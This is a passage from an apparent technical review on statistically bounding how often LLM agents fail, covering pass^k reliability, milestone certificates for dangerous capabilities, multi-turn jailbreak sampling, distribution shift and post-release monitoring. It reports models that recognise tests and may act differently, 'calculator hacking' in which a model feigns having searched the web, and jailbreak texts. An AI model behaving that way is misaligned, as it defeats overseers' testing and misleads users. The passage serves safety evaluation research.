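A developer can use such a lower bound to prove that a model exceeds a very strict limit, but not that it stays within one. The upper bounds in these experiments came from Clopper–Pearson and lay between 3.8 and 28.4 per cent. They were this high because 1,000 tokens amounted to only 11 to 95 replies. More samples would lower them at the usual rate. The tree search cannot easily supply an upper bound, because it would have to find harmless replies that together account for almost all the probability. If each token has a probability of one half on average, a particular reply of 128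 tokens adds only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ to that total.

For an agent, the tree also branches whenever a customer or tool responds, and the probabilities of those branches are usually unknown. Requiring harm to be irreversible excludes some rules too. A refund before verification remains a violation whatever the agent does next, but if the agent hasn't sent a required message about a refund, it may still do so.

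### Proving part of the input space safe

A useful upper bound on a very rare failure needs evidence from outside the sample. Ray and Thakkar obtain it by proving that a program cannot fail on most of its inputs, and sampling only the rest. Suppose a proof covers everything except a region with probability w. If the program fails on a share r of the inputs in that region, then f = wr. To show that f is at most τ, the analyst only has to show that r is at most τ/w, which takes about

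3w/τ

clean runs in the region at 95 per cent confidence. For τ at one in a billion, plain sampling needs about 3 billion runs. If proof covers all but 0.1 per cent of the inputs, 3 million are enough, and if it covers all but one in a million, 3,000 are enough. These figures are calculations, not experimental results.

DiSE divides the inputs according to the program's own branches. In one example, a monitoring program always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, and only 0.57 per cent of inputs are 50 or higher. An automatic prover confirms the first branch in one step. The prover cannot analyse the condition in the other branch, so DiSE samples there, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run on an ordinary input. DiSE chooses at each point whether another proof attempt or more samples would reduce the uncertainty more, and its intervals remain sound whenever it stops.

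In tests on 126 small programs from a software verification competition, DiSE determined the probability exactly for 59, compared with 51 for a method that used only proof. Plain sampling still did better than DiSE on 62 of the 126. Ray and Thakkar also found that plain sampling took less computation for events with a probability above about 1 per cent.

The method has requirements that ordinary programs often meet but LLM agents don't. A prover can analyse a condition such as "if x is below 50" when it is written in the program. An LLM has no explicit branch for customers who ask about opening hours. Its response depends on billions of parameters, so no current prover could show that it handles all those messages correctly. Treating the LLM's random seed as another input, as Ray and Thakkar do for randomised programs, makes the agent deterministic but no easier to analyse. The method also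 requires the exact input distribution, which nobody knows for customer messages.

The software around the LLM is an ordinary program, though, and proving something about it can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the shop's software gives the agent access to the refund tool only if the customer has a recent order, which is true in 5 per cent of cases. If the shop proves that the software enforces this, the agent can't break a refund rule in the other 95 per cent. The shop then needs 149 runs without a violation on cases with recent orders, instead of 2,995 on ordinary cases, to show that the agent breaks a refund rule in at most 0.1 per cent of all cases. The 5 per cent has to be accurate, and if the shop estimates it from records, the bound has to account for the uncertainty in that estimate. The proof doesn't help with the 40-step deadline, which the agent can miss in any conversation.

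## How does risk grow over repeated attempts?

A bound on f describes a single run, but the shop's agent may handle a thousand cases a week. Since n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If each run independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over 10 runs, 9.5 per cent over 100 and 63 per cent over 1,000. While the number of runs multiplied by the failure rate is small, the probability is close to that product, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs.

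The number of clean test runs the shop needs grows in proportion to the number of cases it wants to cover. The 2,995 clean runs that limit f to 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence still allow a chance as high as 63 per cent of a failure in the first thousand cases. To limit that chance to 5 per cent, f must be at most about 0.005 per cent. Showing this at the same confidence takes about 58,400 clean runs, or about 58 for each case covered.

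The formula holds if every customer brings a new task from the task distribution, but not if the same task is repeated. Suppose the agent always fails on 1 per cent of tasks and never fails on the rest. If 100 customers bring different tasks, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. If one customer sends the same request 100 times, the chance is 1 per cent, but if the agent fails on that request, it fails all 100 times.

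Attackers do repeat prompts, and they choose which ones. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one harmful reply after about 700 tries. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) applies the formula to repeated replies to one prompt and reports that, for the more safety-tuned models, most of the risk came from prompts that looked safe when the software always picked the most likely token.

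### When every run has to succeed

A customer-service agent should handle the same request correctly every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that k independent runs on the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, then

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ over the tasks.

People often replace pass^k, the average chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, with the average success rate to the power k, but the two can differ. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 80 per cent, and 0.8⁴ is 41 per cent, but pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴)/2, or 56 per cent. As k grows, 0.8ᵏ goes to zero, while pass^k levels off at 50 per cent, the share of tasks on which the agent never fails.

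The gap depends on how much the tasks differ. For two runs, pass^2 = p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the intraclass correlation from the section on related runs. In the example, ρ is 0.25, so pass^2 is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore describes an agent by the whole distribution of its success probabilities across tasks. These probabilities are specific to one agent and one checker, so a task that one agent completes unreliably may be easy for another.

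The two probabilities in the example apply to different situations. If four customers each bring a randomly drawn task, the agent has a 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, chance of serving them all correctly. The chance of four successes rises to 56 per cent when one customer makes the same randomly drawn request four times.

To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run each task n times and count the c runs that succeed. The task's score is the share of all possible selections of k runs in which every run succeeded,

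(c choose k) / (n choose k),

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This estimate is correct on average, but for a single task it can be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of one task. The formula gives 1/45, or 2.2 per cent, for pass^8, and the paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's success probability really is 80 per cent, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Averaging over many tasks evens out such errors.

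To get a sound confidence interval for pass^4, an analyst can run each of 100 randomly drawn tasks four times and count a task as passed only if all four runs succeed. If 56 tasks pass, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.46 to 0.66.

### Values for recent agents

In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was about 25 per cent. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent.

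Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Programs checked the final state of the databases, including for any unwanted changes.

| Model | Success in single runs | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
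| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in single runs, yet its pass^20 was more than twice as high. Astra's successes were concentrated on tasks that it almost always completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had more tasks that it completed only some of the time. For Claude Opus 5, raising the average success rate to the power 20 gives 0.03 per cent, which is over a thousand times lower than its actual pass^20.

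The pass^20 values are probably somewhat too high. Li and colleagues estimate each task's contribution as (c/20)²⁰, where c is the number of successes in 20 runs, so a task with 19 successes still adds 0.36. If a task's true success probability is 0.9, its contribution should be 0.12, but this formula gives 0.26 on average.

Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 89 per cent of the tasks. A user who can recognise a good result and discard the others could benefit from that, but the shop can't, because it has already paid any wrong refund from the first run before the second begins.

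Reliability also matters across different cases of the same kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten variants of each task type. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 78.7 per cent of the variants but handled all ten for only 40.6 per cent of the task types. If all variants had been equally difficult, it would have handled all ten for about 9 per cent of the types.

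A list of unreliable tasks is often more useful to developers than a single score. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solved in every run, in some runs or in none. It judges a change to the agent by comparing how many tasks moved into the first group with how many dropped out of it.

### Tasks made of milestones

Some failures require a series of steps. Suppose a fraudster has to get four things from the refund agent in order: a customer's order number, acceptance of that number as proof of identity, a change of bank account, and the refund. How quickly the risk grows with the number of attempts depends on how much progress the fraudster loses after a refusal. The fraudster loses all of it if the shop blocks the conversation and they have to begin again with another customer, but loses only one attempt if they can return the next day and continue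 from the same point.

Developers face the same question when they test whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Complete successes are rare, so they divide the task into milestones, place the agent at the start of each one, and let it try a few times. If it fails every time, the result is a "clean sheet", which is a good outcome because the developers hope the agent can't do the task.

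In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts in deployment such a record covers. In their model, an agent must pass k milestones in order with a budget of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone, not a whole run. An attempt at milestone i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the agent then moves to the next milestone. If the attempt fails, the agent returns to its last checkpoint, which may be the beginning (full reset) or the milestone it just failed (full retention).

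Under full reset, the probability of completing the chain within B attempts is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ.

Under full retention, it is at most

(B choose k) × p₁p₂…pₖ.

Both bounds come from counting where the successes could fall. With four milestones and ten attempts, an agent under full reset needs four successes in a row. The fourth can come at any attempt from 4 to 10, so there are seven possible windows. The agent succeeds throughout a given window with probability at most p₁p₂p₃p₄, and adding the probabilities for the seven windows gives the bound. Under full retention, the successes can fall on any four of the ten attempts, which gives 210 possibilities.

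With a large budget, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the bound under full reset, but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention with four milestones.

### What forty failed attempts certify

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to a record published by Phuong and colleagues in 2024, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the chain might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence.

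The method resembles the zero-failure bound. The analyst keeps only those values of p₁ to p₄ under which forty failed attempts would have a probability of at least 2.5 per cent. Among these, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest, at about one in 16,600, when all four probabilities are 8.8 per cent. Under full reset, the bound stays below 1 per cent for up to 166 windows, or 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the limit is only 10 attempts, because with an eleventh the chance of at least four successes exceeds 1 per cent.

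If the agent had one checkpoint, after the second milestone, the same kind of counting would certify 20 attempts.

More milestones or more tests widen the gap between the two rules. The table gives the certified budgets for the same 1 per cent limit.

| Milestones | Failed attempts at each | Attempts certified, full reset | Attempts certified, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
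| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

A large budget also requires far more testing under full retention than under full reset. To certify a risk of at most 0.01 per cent over a million attempts with four milestones, testers need about 1,200 failed attempts under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

Checkpoints also determine where to test. An agent with a large budget will almost certainly get through a short stretch between two checkpoints, so further tests there add little. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when the permitted risk is very small, the most efficient plan divides nearly all tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that remain hard to complete.

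### The assumptions behind the multiplication

Forty complete runs without a success would show only that a single run has at most an 8.8 per cent chance of succeeding. Forty attempts at separate milestones lower that limit to one in 16,600. This reduction comes entirely from multiplying four probabilities, which is valid only if the model's assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the agent can reach the goal only through the chain of milestones, without skipping any or keeping progress that the reset rule says it loses. If the fraudster can buy order numbers elsewhere, they no longer need to pass the first milestone, so the tests there no longer reduce the risk.

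The model also requires that the chance of success at milestone i never exceeds pᵢ, whatever has happened before. The agent may have a memory, change its strategy or receive help from a user, as long as none of this raises that chance above pᵢ. An agent that learns from its failed attempts could break this condition. The condition could also fail if the states an agent reaches on its own differ from the prepared test states, which the next section discusses.

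Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a counterexample to show that the bound can fail if pᵢ is only an average success rate. Suppose a hidden fault is present in 1 per cent of campaigns, where a campaign is one series of attempts. An attempt always succeeds when the fault is present and always fails otherwise. Testers who make each attempt in a fresh campaign measure a success rate of 1 per cent at every milestone. For two milestones and two attempts, the bound is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The true probability is 1 per cent, 100 times the bound, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

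For the refund agent, the hidden fault could be a bad update that switches off several checks at once, or a phrase that makes the LLM ignore all of its instructions. Testing each milestone separately can't reveal such a link. Testers would have to continue runs from milestones that an attacker has actually reached, as importance splitting does.

If the outcomes at different milestones may depend on one another in any way, most of the improvement disappears. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a bound by Bishop and Povyakalo for software components that makes no assumption about dependence. For the forty failed attempts, the bound limits the probability of one uninterrupted pass through all four milestones to about 9 per cent, no better than the limit from forty complete runs.

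A shared cause lowers the risk when an attacker needs only one success. In 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the attempts all succeed or fail together because of the same hidden fault, the chance stays at 1 per cent. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence therefore overestimates the risk when one success is enough and underestimates it when the attacker needs several in a row.

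### Conversations with many turns

One way to bound the risk of a conversation is to multiply the lower bounds on the probability that each reply is safe. If every reply has at least a 99 per cent chance of being safe, whatever came before it, then the chance that 50 replies are all safe is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that this bound weakens quickly as conversations get longer, and tries to tighten it by grouping similar stages of a conversation and modelling how the margin of safety changes from turn to turn.

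Another way is to sample whole conversations and count the harmful ones. As with the steps of a run, this works however the turns depend on one another. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* for 68 scenarios involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons. For each scenario, they generated 100 questions related to a harmful request and linked those that were moderately similar in meaning. A random process picked five questions for each conversation, usually by following the links. In one version, it moved towards the harmful request after the model answered and back towards milder questions after a refusal. In another, it drew questions at random and put a jailbreak text, written to override the model's safety training, before a fifth of the questions.

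They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of model, scenario and process, and computed a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for each. For DeepSeek-R1 in the cybercrime scenarios with jailbreak texts, the median interval was 72 to 94 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the chemical and biological scenarios, it was 0.1 to 10.6 per cent under all processes. GPT-4o classified the replies as harmful or not, and the intervals do not account for its classification errors.

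In 157 of 160 combinations in the cybercrime scenarios, DeepSeek-R1's lower bound was more than five percentage points above its rate of harmful replies to single questions. Some of that difference is expected because five questions give a model five chances to fail. Wang and colleagues also found that context matters, and they give examples of questions that models refused when asked alone but answered in the middle of a conversation. Longer conversations raised the bounds for three of the five models examined but hardly changed them for the other two.

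Fifty conversations are too few to show that a model is safe against repeated attempts. Even if none is harmful, the confidence interval for the rate of harmful conversations extends to 7.1 per cent, and at that rate 100 conversations would almost certainly include a harmful one.

A real attacker can also choose the questions instead of drawing them at random. If randomly drawn conversations succeed at least 72 per cent of the time, the lower end of the interval, some particular conversation must succeed at least that often, so an attacker who finds it also succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time. The upper end does not limit an attacker who chooses the questions, because they may find a conversation that succeeds far more often than the average.

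## Do the bounds hold when deployment differs from testing?

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the test and real use. If the refund agent passes 2,995 independent test runs, the bound of 0.1 per cent on f applies only to the tasks, tools and simulated customers in the test. More test runs would only give a more precise estimate of f under those conditions.

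Applying the bound to real customers requires another assumption. For the milestone certificates in the previous section, this was the cap on success probabilities in deployment, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the "transport assumption". They point out that the tests do not check it.

### What can change

The mix of tasks can change even if the agent handles each task as it did in testing. For example, a larger share of customers may dispute a charge after Christmas. The environment can also change. The payment service may introduce a new error message, customers may discover which phrases make the agent give in, and some may send their own AI agents to negotiate.

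The agent itself changes when the provider updates the LLM, when the shop edits the instructions, or when the agent's memory fills with notes from earlier cases. The agent may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so its behaviour can change on release even though nobody has altered anything.

Bensalem and colleagues also describe "generative drift", in which the LLM's randomness produces kinds of plans not seen before. But if the probabilities of the plans stay the same, this is ordinary randomness, not a distribution shift.

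### Reweighting for a new mix of tasks

If only the mix of tasks has changed, the shop can reuse its old runs by weighting them, as in importance sampling. The weight of a run is the density ratio of its task x:

w(x) = probability of x in deployment / probability of x in testing.

To estimate the failure probability in deployment, the shop adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the number of runs.

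The example agent fails on 1 per cent of plain returns and 40 per cent of disputed charges. Disputes made up 10 per cent of the shop's 1,000 test runs, but the shop now expects 30 per cent.

| Task type | Share in testing | Share in deployment | Weight | Runs | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain returns | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 900 | 9 | 7 |
| Disputed charges | 10% | 30% | 3 | 100 | 40 | 120 |

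The unweighted failure rate is 4.9 per cent, and the weighted one is 127/1,000, or 12.7 per cent.

The weighted estimate is less precise than 1,000 runs would suggest, because much of it depends on only 100 disputes. The effective sample size, the same rule of thumb as for importance sampling, gives a rough idea of the loss:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 1,444 ≈ 692.

This number depends only on the weights, not on which runs failed. Most failures here are among the heavily weighted disputes, so the estimate is really about as precise as one from 500 runs drawn from the new mix.

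A shop that expects the mix to change can stratify its tests by choosing in advance how many runs to do for each task type. Running 500 returns and 500 disputes instead of 900 and 100 reduces the half-width of an approximate 95 per cent interval for the new mix from 2.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

Stratification also gives a sound bound. Suppose 5 of the 500 returns and 200 of the 500 disputes fail. One-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds at 97.5 per cent confidence put the failure probability at no more than 2.3 per cent for returns and 44.5 per cent for disputes. Both bounds hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. For a mix with 30 per cent disputes, f is therefore at most 0.7 × 2.3 + 0.3 × 44.5, or about 15 per cent. If disputes rise to half of the tasks, the bound becomes about 23 per cent, which the shop can calculate without running the agent again.

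All of this requires the agent's failure probability on a given task to be the same in testing and deployment. Statisticians call a shift that meets this condition a covariate shift. If customers with disputes are also angrier after Christmas, "disputed charge" no longer describes the same task, and the shop needs finer categories, with fewer runs in each. Testing must also have included every type of task that occurs in deployment, because the weighted average leaves out any type with no runs.

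Real requests don't come with a known probability, so the density ratio may be hard to calculate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate it from distances. They represent each trace as a point in a multidimensional space and measure its distance to the k-th nearest training trace and to the k-th nearest deployment trace. If the deployment trace is closer, traces like this one are probably more common in deployment. The weight is the training distance divided by the deployment distance, raised to the power of the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a deployment trace at half the distance of the training trace gives a raw weight of 1,024. Because the estimate is so sensitive, they cap the weights, which makes them more stable but no longer exact.

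They also assume covariate shift, which is easy to defend in their setting because they weight whole traces, and whether a trace satisfies a formula cannot depend on where the trace came from. A team that weights tasks can't be sure the assumption holds, because the verdict on a task also depends on the agent's behaviour, which may differ in deployment.

### Worst cases for an unknown shift

If the shop can't say how the distribution will change, it may still be able to put a limit on how much it will change. Three kinds of limit lead to simple bounds. In each case, let f₀ be the upper bound that testing gave on the failure probability.

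The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Failure is an event, so if the distance between the testing and deployment distributions is at most d, the failure probability in deployment is at most f₀ + d. In the worst case, the shift moves a share d of all runs from tasks that always pass to tasks that always fail.

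A limit on the density ratio constrains rare events more tightly. If no case is more than c times as likely in deployment as in testing, then the failure rate in deployment is at most c × f₀, where f₀ is the failure rate in testing.

The shop may instead know that a share u of its cases will be of types it never tested, and that the rest will resemble the tested ones. It then has to assume that all cases of the untested types fail, which gives u + (1 − u) × f₀.

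| Assumed limit | Bound if f₀ = 0.1% | Bound if f₀ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Total-variation distance of 0.02 | 2.1% | 2.01% |
| Density ratio of 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Untested share of 5% | 5.1% | 5.01% |

Reducing f₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent takes ten times as many clean runs, but it substantially lowers the bound only when the density ratio is limited. In the other two rows, almost all of the bound comes from the assumed shift.

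A limit on how far the task distribution can shift covers only a change in the mix of tasks. If the shop can justify a limit on how far the distribution of whole traces can shift, the same formulas also cover new tools, a new model and an agent that behaves differently in testing than in deployment. That limit is much harder to justify before release.

### Where the size of the shift could come from

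The shop can compare the task types in its tests with those in recent traffic. When disputes rise from 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, the total-variation distance between the two mixes is 0.20 and the largest density ratio is 3. From the tested rate of 4.9 per cent, the worst-case formulas give 24.9 per cent using the distance and 14.7 per cent using the ratio, compared with 12.7 per cent from reweighting. Both measures may still understate the change, because tasks can also change within a type. Comparing individual messages doesn't solve this problem, because hardly any two are identical and a naive comparison would put the distance at almost 1.

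The share of requests that belong to untested types is easier to estimate. If 38 of 1,000 randomly chosen recent requests fall outside every tested type, the share is below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound and the bound on f₀ can each be wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the combined result has only 90 per cent confidence. The shop could also limit the share that reaches the agent by sending unfamiliar requests to a human, although the program that detects them will make mistakes.

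Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after OpenAI released several GPT-5 models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way.

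Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst one for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 35.2. A developer who assumed that rates never rise more than fivefold after release would have been wrong.

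To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment, so the mix of tasks necessarily matched real use. Any remaining error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and these differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

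An outdated mix of conversations also makes the estimates less accurate. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

None of these methods produces a guaranteed limit. If the shop assumes a total-variation distance of 0.02 and the true distance is 0.10, the bound should be 10.1 per cent instead of 2.1, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

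### Temporal-logic properties under shift

Robotics researchers face this problem whenever they test a machine in a simulator. They often write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic to numerical quantities such as speed or height. An STL formula gives each trace a robustness score, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The wider the margin, the further the score is from zero. For the rule "always stay above 60 feet", the score is the lowest height in the trace minus 60.

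Analysts often want to predict, while a run is still in progress, how robustly it will satisfy the formula. Conformal prediction gives these forecasts a safety margin. The analyst makes forecasts for K calibration runs whose outcomes are known, records how far each forecast was above the true robustness, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For a new run from the same distribution, the true robustness is at least the forecast minus the margin with probability 1 − δ or more. With 500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2, the margin is the 401st smallest error.

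If the mix of runs changes in a known way, the analyst can use the density ratio here too. In the weighted version used by Wang and colleagues, a calibration run that is three times as common in deployment as in testing counts three times when the analyst locates the margin. Wang and colleagues monitor the effective sample size to judge how much the deployment data can contribute.

Robust conformal prediction handles an unknown shift. If the total-variation distance is at most d, the method uses an error further up the list, at position (K + 1)(1 − δ + d), rounded up. For d = 0.172, this is the 487th smallest of the 500 errors. Once d reaches δ, the position is past the end of the list, so the method gives no finite margin. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) has the same limit for the related task of using only simulated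 paths to compute a region that will contain a real machine's path. A shop that permits failures in 1 per cent of runs would therefore get no assurance from this approach if the distance could be 2 per cent.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the robust method on simulated drones. The drones had to fly around 14 obstacles, and the formula required one of them to reach its goal without a collision. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. The researchers set a target coverage of 80 per cent and repeated the experiment 50 times, each time with 500 calibration runs and 100 test runs. The robust method's coverage centred above the target. For a second formula, which also required the swarm to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, the ordinary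 method's coverage fell short of the target.

They also compared three forecasting models on one set of 100 test runs, with a coverage target of 70 per cent. Coverage was 78, 69 and 87 per cent. The 69 per cent result is well within the variation expected from 100 runs. Two other versions of the method, which identify the part of a formula at risk, covered all 100 runs with every model, so their margins were wider than necessary.

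The experiment confirms the mathematics, but the researchers estimated the distance from runs of the changed system, which a developer doesn't have before release. They did this to validate the method, and suggest that users treat the distance as a setting they choose. Their estimates also show that a small change can produce a large distance. Reducing the speed by less than 2 per cent produced distances between about 0.08 and 0.22. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), moving the starting position of a box by a centimetre in each direction gave a distance of 0.05 for a robot arm. It would be a strong claim that the distance stays within 0.02 for an agent that deals with real customers.

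These methods carry over only partly to LLM agents. A requirement such as "the agent told the customer" has no natural margin, unlike "refunds total at most 500 dollars". Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees for agents that weaken in proportion to the deviation from the tested conditions, but they note that nobody yet has a suitable measure of distance between the meanings of two plans. The simple bound f₀ + d weakens in this way and needs no robustness scores, but the shop still has to find d.

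### Agents that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own runs and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A separate copy of the model made these judgements afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the model distinguished tests from real use while it was acting.

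There is some evidence that models can tell testing from deployment. In tests of whether a model pursues goals it shouldn't or games its tasks, between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of runs contained explicit reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and attributed the ability mainly to training on instructions, not to model size.

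Recognising a test matters for the bound only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a review, reports that models can take fewer covert actions when they reason explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers remove that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests, and another that found little effect from explicit reasoning about evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error can go either way, since a model may also behave worse in a test because it detects that its actions have no consequences. The effect evidently differs between models and tests, so a small average effect does not establish that the bound for a particular agent will hold.

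Reweighting can't fix this, because it only works if the agent behaves the same way on the same task in testing and deployment. Suppose the agent believes it is being tested in 99 per cent of test runs but only 5 per cent of real cases. Then in 2,995 test runs without a failure, it believed the case was real in only about 30. Thirty runs without a failure give an upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure probability in such cases, so the bound for deployment is about 9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

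Even that calculation requires knowing which 30 runs they were. A developer can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model makes such remarks in safety tests and in real traffic, but warns that a model that makes none may still be aware of being tested. If the agent recognises every test, the shop has no runs to reweight.

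The alternative is to make tests resemble real use more closely. When Williams and colleagues continued real conversations instead of writing test prompts, all three of their measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real traffic. Agents with tools are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model must not act on live systems. The researchers had another LLM simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulating LLM could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only copies of network services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

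A shop could do something similar with old customer conversations and logged responses from its payment service. But if the agent does something no earlier run did, the logs contain no response to copy.

### Sampling after release

Once the agent is in use, the shop can check a random sample of real runs. The sample comes from the deployment distribution, so it includes the effects of every change described above, and the ordinary intervals apply without an assumed limit on the shift. If the checks happen afterwards and don't affect the run, the agent also can't tell which runs the shop will review.

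Changes in the mix of tasks are the quickest to detect, because nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded. If disputes rise from 10 to 30 per cent of cases, the change will be obvious after a hundred requests.

Changes in the failure rate take longer to detect. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases a week, people review 100 of them, and f is 1 per cent instead of the 0.1 per cent indicated in testing. After three weeks, there is a 95 per cent chance that the 300 reviewed cases include at least one failure. A single failure would be weak evidence that f is higher than 0.1 per cent, since 26 per cent of such samples would contain at least one even at that rate. Two or more failures would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of seeing them is 80 per cent if f is 1 per cent and less than 4 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. By then, the agent will have failed in about 30 of its 3,000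 cases.

A smaller increase is very hard to detect. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the shop needs to check about 13,000 runs. That takes three months if it checks every case, or two and a half years if it checks 100 a week. These figures assume the shop analyses the results once, at the end. If it analyses them every week, it needs a confidence sequence.

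Programs can check the rules on verification and the 40-step deadline in every run, which leaves people free to read messages. A failure rate of 1 per cent on those rules would then probably show up within about two days. The shop can also limit damage by giving the agent only a few cases at first and checking all of them. If the agent handles 299 real cases without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 per cent under the conditions of those weeks.

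Conditions can keep changing during deployment. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. Changes to a model's instructions during its lifetime may explain part of this variation. A sample from the first month is therefore weak evidence about the sixth, and a model update requires a new sample.

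A sample can also leave out some of the traffic. The OpenAI study excluded business customers, developers who use the model through its API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed their data to be used. If failures are more common in the excluded traffic, the measured rate is too low. The grader can also make errors. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but any kind of misbehaviour it misses both times is left out of both.

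Even large samples are likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including such a failure, and if it did, the harm would already have happened.

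## What has been found when agents were checked this way?

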